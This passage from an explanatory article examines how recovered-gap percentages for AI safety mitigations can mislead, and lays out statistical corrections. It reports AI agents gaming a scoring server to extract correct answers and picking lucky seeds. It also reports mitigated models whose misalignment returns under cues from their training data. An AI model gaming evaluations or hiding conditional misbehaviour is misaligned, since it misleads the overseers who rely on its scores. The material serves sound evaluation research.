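Dividing the rows more finely lowers the expected minimum further. If the developer splits each failure type into four equal rows without adding prompts, the report has 40 rows, each with a standard error of 20 points, and the lowest estimate averages about 17%, so a developer's mitigation would look worse if they reported the results in more detail. Using four times as many prompts without splitting the rows would raise the expected minimum to about 52%.

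Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem in measures of how much a model's accuracy differs between groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures they tested, including the difference between the best and worst group, exaggerated the true differences. The exaggeration grew with the number of groups because each group was smaller. They note that this pattern depends on the even split, because a few very uneven groups can produce as much noise as many equal ones.

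Dividing prompts finely also quickly leaves too little data in each subgroup. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) points out that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes used to define them. Ten yes-or-no features of a prompt, such as whether it is long or contains code, give 1,024 combinations. The developer has only 400 prompts per failure type, too few for even one prompt per combination.

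A bootstrap doesn't remove the bias, because resampling adds a second layer of noise to the first. Lum and colleagues showed this for the variance between groups. They simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and calculated ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance. In 1,000 repetitions, none of the intervals contained the true value of zero. After they corrected for both layers of noise, more than 99% of the intervals contained it.

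Their basic correction is easy to apply to a recovery table. It subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance of the results:

$$\text{estimated true variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\text{SE}_i^2$$

where *K* is the number of rows and $\bar R$ is the mean recovery. For B, working in percentage points, this is 92 − 222. The result is negative, so the convention is to treat it as zero. B's recoveries of 40% to 60% are therefore consistent with the same true recovery for every failure type, and the developer shouldn't claim that B works worst on sycophancy or power seeking. For A, the calculation is 1,606 − 372, or 1,234, which is a standard deviation of about 35 points. That is a rough estimate from four rows, but it suggests that A's unevenness is mostly real.

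The developer can also avoid the bias by dividing the prompts in half, using one half to find the row with the lowest recovery and the other to estimate that row's recovery. In the example with ten equal failure types, the estimate from the second half would average 60%. However, estimates from half the prompts are noisier, so the first half may not identify the worst row.

### Test a claim about every failure type

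Instead of estimating the minimum, the developer can test a claim such as "every failure type recovers at least 50%". An intersection-union test supports this claim at the 5% level if each failure type passes its own one-sided test at that level. Berger and Hsu (1996) discuss such tests in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, for trials where two versions of a drug may have to match on several measures.

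For each row, the test asks whether the measured improvement exceeds half the gap by enough to rule out chance:

$$\frac{(u-m)-0.5(u-r)}{\text{standard error of the numerator}} > 1.645$$

This is the calculation behind Fieller's interval, used in one direction only.

Unlike picking out unusual rows from a table of 24, testing ten failure types doesn't require a stricter threshold for each test, because every test has to pass. If the claim is false, at least one failure type truly recovers less than 50%, and its test has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake. Requiring the other tests to pass as well can only make a mistaken claim less likely.

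The opposite rule, in which success on any one measure is enough, does need an adjustment. The FDA guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains that if a drug has no effect and each independent measure has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is about 7% for three measures and 22% for ten. A developer who tests ten failure types and advertises whichever improved raises the chance of a false success in the same way.

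When every test must pass, good mitigations often fail. In the example where all ten failure types truly recover 60%, each has only a 26% chance of passing a test for recovery above 50%, and the chance that all ten pass is about one in 700,000. For an 80% chance that all ten pass, the developer would need standard errors of about 2.7 points instead of 10, which takes around 13 times as many prompts. If the true recoveries were 80%, the original number of prompts would give a 40% chance.

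The list of required failure types should therefore include only those the claim needs. *Co-Primary and Multiple Primary Endpoints*, a guide to trial design, describes how trials acquire extra main measures because regulators, insurers and patient groups each want their own. Safety evaluations could acquire extra failure types in the same way. But a developer who drops a failure type from the list has to decide to do so before seeing the results, and state the omission in the claim.

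By the same reasoning, the developer can get a valid lower limit for the true minimum by calculating a one-sided 95% lower limit for each failure type and taking the lowest. The table shows this calculation for B, with 400 prompts per failure type and each model's answers treated as independent samples.

| Failure type | Recovery with B | One-sided 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 40% | 30% |
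| Deception | 60% | 40% |
| Reward hacking | 50% | 31% |
| Power seeking | 40% | −16% |

B's lowest recovery is 40%, but the evidence supports only the claim that every failure type recovers at least −16%, so the developer can't rule out a small increase in power seeking. The corresponding limit for A is −82%.

More power-seeking prompts would help most. If B's measured rates are correct, about 2,000 prompts per model would give the developer an even chance of showing that at least 20% of the power-seeking gap is recovered. The limits for the other three failure types are already above 20%.

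### The worst row may be missing from the table

A minimum covers only the rows the developer tested. *Conditional misalignment*, published in April 2026, is the clearest evidence that the most important row can be missing. The researchers tested three mitigations for emergent misalignment by asking the resulting models the field's eight standard questions, with 100 answers to each, and then asking the questions again with cues from the training data.

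To test mixing, they combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that asked for the answer in a Python template, and the questions had nothing to do with programming. To test later fine-tuning, they trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. In one of their inoculation experiments, they trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt asking for wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

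| Mitigation | Model | Standard prompts | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing, with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Later fine-tuning on benign data | GPT-4o | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Inoculation, answers written by another model | GPT-4.1 | About 0% | 21.6% |
| Inoculation, answers written by GPT-4.1 itself | GPT-4.1 | About 0% | 11.6% |

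On the standard prompts, all three mitigations look almost completely successful, but with the cue, mixing in benign data does very little. Increasing the share of benign data from 10% to 80% reduced GPT-4o's misalignment only from 25.0% to 22.3%. If we treat the model with 10% benign data as unmitigated and use zero as the reference, the recovery is 11%. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 43.3% to 31.2%, a recovery of 28%.

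A larger share of benign data can make some rows worse while the average improves. GPT-4o's average misalignment when the cue was present rose steadily as the share of insecure code increased, but misalignment on some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares, and the intervals at the peak and the low point didn't overlap.

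The result for later fine-tuning is much less alarming than the study's overall conclusion suggests. Misalignment returned with the cue on two of the eight questions, but the average rate was only 0.41%. The 90% insecure-code mixture gave 25.0% with the same system prompt, so the recovery was probably around 98% even in this row. Whether the remaining 0.41% matters depends on how severe the misalignment is.

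Inoculation produced the most extreme case, in an experiment where GPT-4.1 learned to answer personal questions as Hitler would. Without a mitigation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt used the same formatting as the training data. The researchers trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, and the researchers excluded the tenth from further analysis. The nine models gave their name as Hitler almost every time with the inoculation prompt.

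The unmitigated model never did so with that prompt. The gap in this row was therefore zero, and the mitigation created a failure of nearly 100 points. The recovered-gap percentage is undefined when the gap is zero. A rule that drops rows with small gaps would omit the worst result in the experiment unless the developer also published the point changes.

The cues were also hard to predict. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" means the opposite of the inoculation prompt, but it also triggered the Hitler persona at substantial rates. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases triggered it. In models trained on data in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, a similar classroom framing raised misalignment to 7.1% in GPT-4.1 but only to 0.3% in GPT-4o.

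These experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers describe as a toy setting, and didn't test reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* also cites a more realistic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on similar tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who measured both would find a recovery of 100% on the chat-like tests and as little as 30% on the agent tests.

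A developer who knows the training data can add rows for the most likely cues. These should include prompts with the same format and subject as the harmful examples. For inoculation, they should also include the inoculation prompt, paraphrases of it and its opposite. All three models need to answer these prompts, because a cue alone might cause misbehaviour. One check for this used models trained on secure code, which showed almost no misalignment under the benign system prompts that triggered it in the inoculated models.

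Outside evaluators usually don't have the training data, and the researchers think these evaluators would be unlikely to guess the cues. Testing a wider range of prompts may help find the cues, but nobody knows how reliably. A claim about the worst failure type should therefore name the prompts tested as well as the failure types, for example "the lowest recovery was 40% on standard prompts, and we did not test prompts resembling the training data".

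## Check a published headline figure

A reader who sees a recovery percentage in an abstract or a news story usually can't rerun the study, but can ask what the number is based on. These nine questions cover the choices most likely to change that number.

1. What do 0% and 100% stand for, and what did the models at those two points score?
2. Which failure types, datasets and prompts does the figure include, and which did the researchers leave out?
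3. Did they average the percentages, or average the rates and then divide?
4. How much weight does each row have, and did they set the weights before seeing the results?
5. How large is the smallest gap, in percentage points and in standard errors?
6. What are the highest and lowest recoveries?
7. Which row is worst, and how much misbehaviour remains there?
8. How far could the figure move with new test items or another training run?
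9. How many attempts did the researchers score on the same test before reporting this one?

Few papers answer all nine questions. If a paper doesn't give the reference, readers can't interpret the percentage. If other answers are missing, they can still use it, but only as a result for the rows the researchers tested.

### The 97% figure

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported recovering 97% of the gap on a weak-to-strong task, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. Both had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples, some of them incorrectly, and the challenge was to train the student well without access to the correct labels.

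Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, proposing training methods, running experiments and sending the student's predictions to a server that returned a recovery score. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap within five days, after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23%.

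A recovery of 0% matches the teacher's performance and 100% matches that of the same student trained on correct labels, so a recovery of 97% is not 97% accuracy. If the teacher chose the preferred reply 60% of the time and the student trained on correct labels 80% of the time, a recovery of 97% would mean 79.4% accuracy, and 23% would mean 64.6%. If the gap were 5 points instead of 20, the agents' lead over the human-tuned methods would be only 3.7 points of accuracy. Wen and colleagues chose the two models partly because the gap between them was "substantial", but they don't give its size in the text.

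Some of the test comparisons were new examples from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the datasets that also supplied the training examples. The others came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which the student had not trained on. The researchers report one overall figure and don't explain how they combined the results, so the 97% could include a weaker result on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

The reference matters more on unfamiliar data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) shows this for reward models, which predict the replies people will prefer. It compares students with a strong model trained on correct labels from the test domain. A strong model trained on correct labels from a different domain falls 5.22 points short of that reference. Students trained on a weak teacher's labels fall a further 1.15 points short with ordinary training, but only 0.23 with a method called ANCHOR.

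ANCHOR removes 80% of the loss due to weak labels (0.92 of 1.15 points), but only 14% of the shortfall relative to the model trained on the test domain (0.92 of 6.37 points). In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on correct labels presumably learned from the HelpSteer examples too, so it would also have lost some accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and the 97% would leave out that loss.

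### The best of many attempts

The 97% is also the highest score from a long search. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "a validation set", one used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

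Such a search can add several points without any real improvement. Suppose 100 methods each truly recover 85%, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will average between 97% and 98%. Burns and colleagues measured a milder version of the problem in 2023. When they used the correct test labels to decide when to stop training, recovery on language tasks was about 10 points higher than when they used only the weak labels. They called this "cheating" and did not count it as a valid method.

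Some agents went further and extracted correct answers from the server. An agent could submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, then learn from the higher score which answer was right. No practical limit on submissions prevented this, because the agents budgeted their attempts. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. But picking lucky seeds is harder to police, since ordinary trial and error on a test set has a similar effect.

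But selection can't plausibly explain the whole difference between 97% and 23%. The write-up describes five other methods the agents found, with recoveries of 93%, 78%, 75%, 68% and 62%. These are also selected results, but even the lowest is well over twice the human-tuned figure. So the agents almost certainly found better methods for this test, even if the best one's true recovery is below 97%.

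It is less clear how well the search would do if repeated. A second team of nine agents, which had no assigned starting directions, reached almost three times the human-tuned figure, or somewhat under 69%. Because the set-up differed and each condition had only one team, nobody can tell how much of the 28-point difference was luck. Wen and colleagues report the 97% without an uncertainty interval.

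The comparison with people is also narrow, because the two researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents started with those methods and were free to invent new ones. The researchers reached 23% after a week of tuning, and two people with the same freedom and number of submissions as the agents might have done better.

### Mathematics, code and a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks: judging whether a maths solution was correct and judging whether a piece of code was correct. They allowed themselves to change the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports the results.

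| Method | Chat preferences | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 97% | 94% | 47% |
| Second method | Not stated | 75% | Negative |

The best method still recovered about twice as much of the gap on code as the human-tuned methods. The second method made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on judgements the student made before any training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

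With the three tasks weighted equally, the best method recovers an arithmetic mean of 79% of the gap and a geometric mean of 75%, with results ranging from 47% to 97%. Calculating a ratio of averages would require the size of each task's gap. The 79% figure is a reasonable summary of the three tasks, but it doesn't describe any one of them well. For a reader planning to use the method on code, a figure closer to 47% is a better estimate.

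Maths and code also had shortcuts that made high recovery easier to get without using the weak teacher or anything the student knows. Agents noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and that they could test code by running it. Methods that relied on patterns in the data kept their high recovery even on the harder maths and code problems that the researchers had set aside as unfamiliar. The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the main search and kept maths and code for testing whether methods transferred.

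In the last test, the researchers tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and another dataset of chat preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the method failed because they asked the model for its preferences by making it choose A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first.

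The published accounts disagree about which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the best method failed to carry over. But the technical write-up identifies it as the method that had recovered 78% on the original chat data. The write-up is more specific and more likely to be right. If so, the trial did not test the 97% method.

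The researchers don't give the gap for this trial, so readers can't convert the 0.5 points into a recovered-gap percentage and average it with the other results. The 0.5 points would be 50% of a 1-point gap but only 5% of a 10-point gap.

The 97% therefore covers one method, one pair of small models and one task, on test data that the agents had used to choose between methods. Averaging the results for chat, maths and code couldn't show whether the method works on a production model, because all three come from the same small student. It also couldn't show whether the method makes a model less deceptive or sycophantic, because none of the tasks measured misbehaviour. And because the researchers had correct labels for every test, an average couldn't show how to recognise a good method when people can't judge the answers themselves, which is the situation weak-to-strong research is meant to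 prepare for.

### How the measure began

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced performance gap recovered to study the difficulty people would have supervising future AI systems. They used small present-day models in place of the human supervisors and larger ones in place of the future systems. The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by a factor of up to ten million.

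They tested three settings and kept the results separate. The table shows recovery when the student simply trained on the teacher's labels.

| Setting | Task | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes-or-no questions from 22 datasets | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess | Finding the best move in a puzzle | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small differences in size |
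| Reward modelling | Predicting which chat reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

An average over the three settings would have depended heavily on the models chosen, because with the same teacher, a larger student recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess. Wen and colleagues' main task resembles reward modelling, the setting where recovery was lowest, so their human-tuned methods' recovery of only 23% is not surprising. This also makes the agents' result more impressive than it would be on an easy task, although the two studies used different models and data.

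For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues published the median recovery. Their best-known improvement added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own confident predictions, even when the teacher disagrees. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap, but on some the change did little or made results worse. The paper includes results for all 22 datasets, identified only by number for confidentiality, so readers can see how bad the worst result is but can't tell which task it came from.

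Training a chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next, improved recovery on chess but helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, it helped to train the student first on the conversation text, without telling it which replies people preferred. This also improved the student trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues used that student's higher score as the reference. Recovery still rose by about 10 to 20 points. With the old reference, some of the general improvement would have counted as recovery.

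They found no method that worked consistently in all three settings. They checked results against correct labels many times during development, but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process to avoid choosing methods that merely suited the test.

### A replication on 21 datasets

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used 25 datasets, mostly the same as those of Burns and colleagues. On four of them, the teacher, the student and the reference all scored above 0.999 out of 1, so there was almost no gap to recover, and EleutherAI excluded them. Recovery was positive on all 21 remaining datasets.

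This is good evidence that a student can outperform a weak teacher on many language tasks, but none of the changes to ordinary training that EleutherAI tried helped consistently. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Others used simple classifiers, fitted to the student's internal activations, to make predictions or to correct or remove doubtful labels. These occasionally beat the student but did badly on many datasets. One graph of the results cuts off some extremely low recoveries, so it doesn't show the full range.

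The confidence term from the original study came closest to success, doing better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the term made no difference, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI used two tests that also account for the size of each difference, and these gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so many of the wins were probably small. The term was also one of three changes to the training objective, which makes one promising result less surprising.

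EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. The agents' later success on chat preferences doesn't contradict this, because the task and the student were different. EleutherAI also cautions that its negative results may not hold for larger models, since Burns and colleagues found the confidence term most useful when the student was much larger than its teacher.

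### A results statement for mitigation A

A developer can answer most of the nine questions in a few lines. For mitigation A, the statement could read:

> A recovered 38.75% of the gap to a better-behaved reference model when we averaged the percentages for four failure types equally (standard error about 10 points), and 61.1% when we averaged the failure rates before calculating the percentage (standard error about 4 points). Recovery ranged from 90% for sycophancy to 0% for power seeking, where the rate stayed at 6%, compared with 1% for the reference model. Misbehaviour remained 9.25 percentage points above the reference on average, with the largest excess, 17 points, in reward hacking. Hallucination went from 3% to 4% on 200 prompts, but neither recovery average includes it because the gap was too small to calculate a reliable percentage. We trained and scored one version of A, used 400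 standard prompts for each of the other failure types, and did not test prompts resembling the training data.
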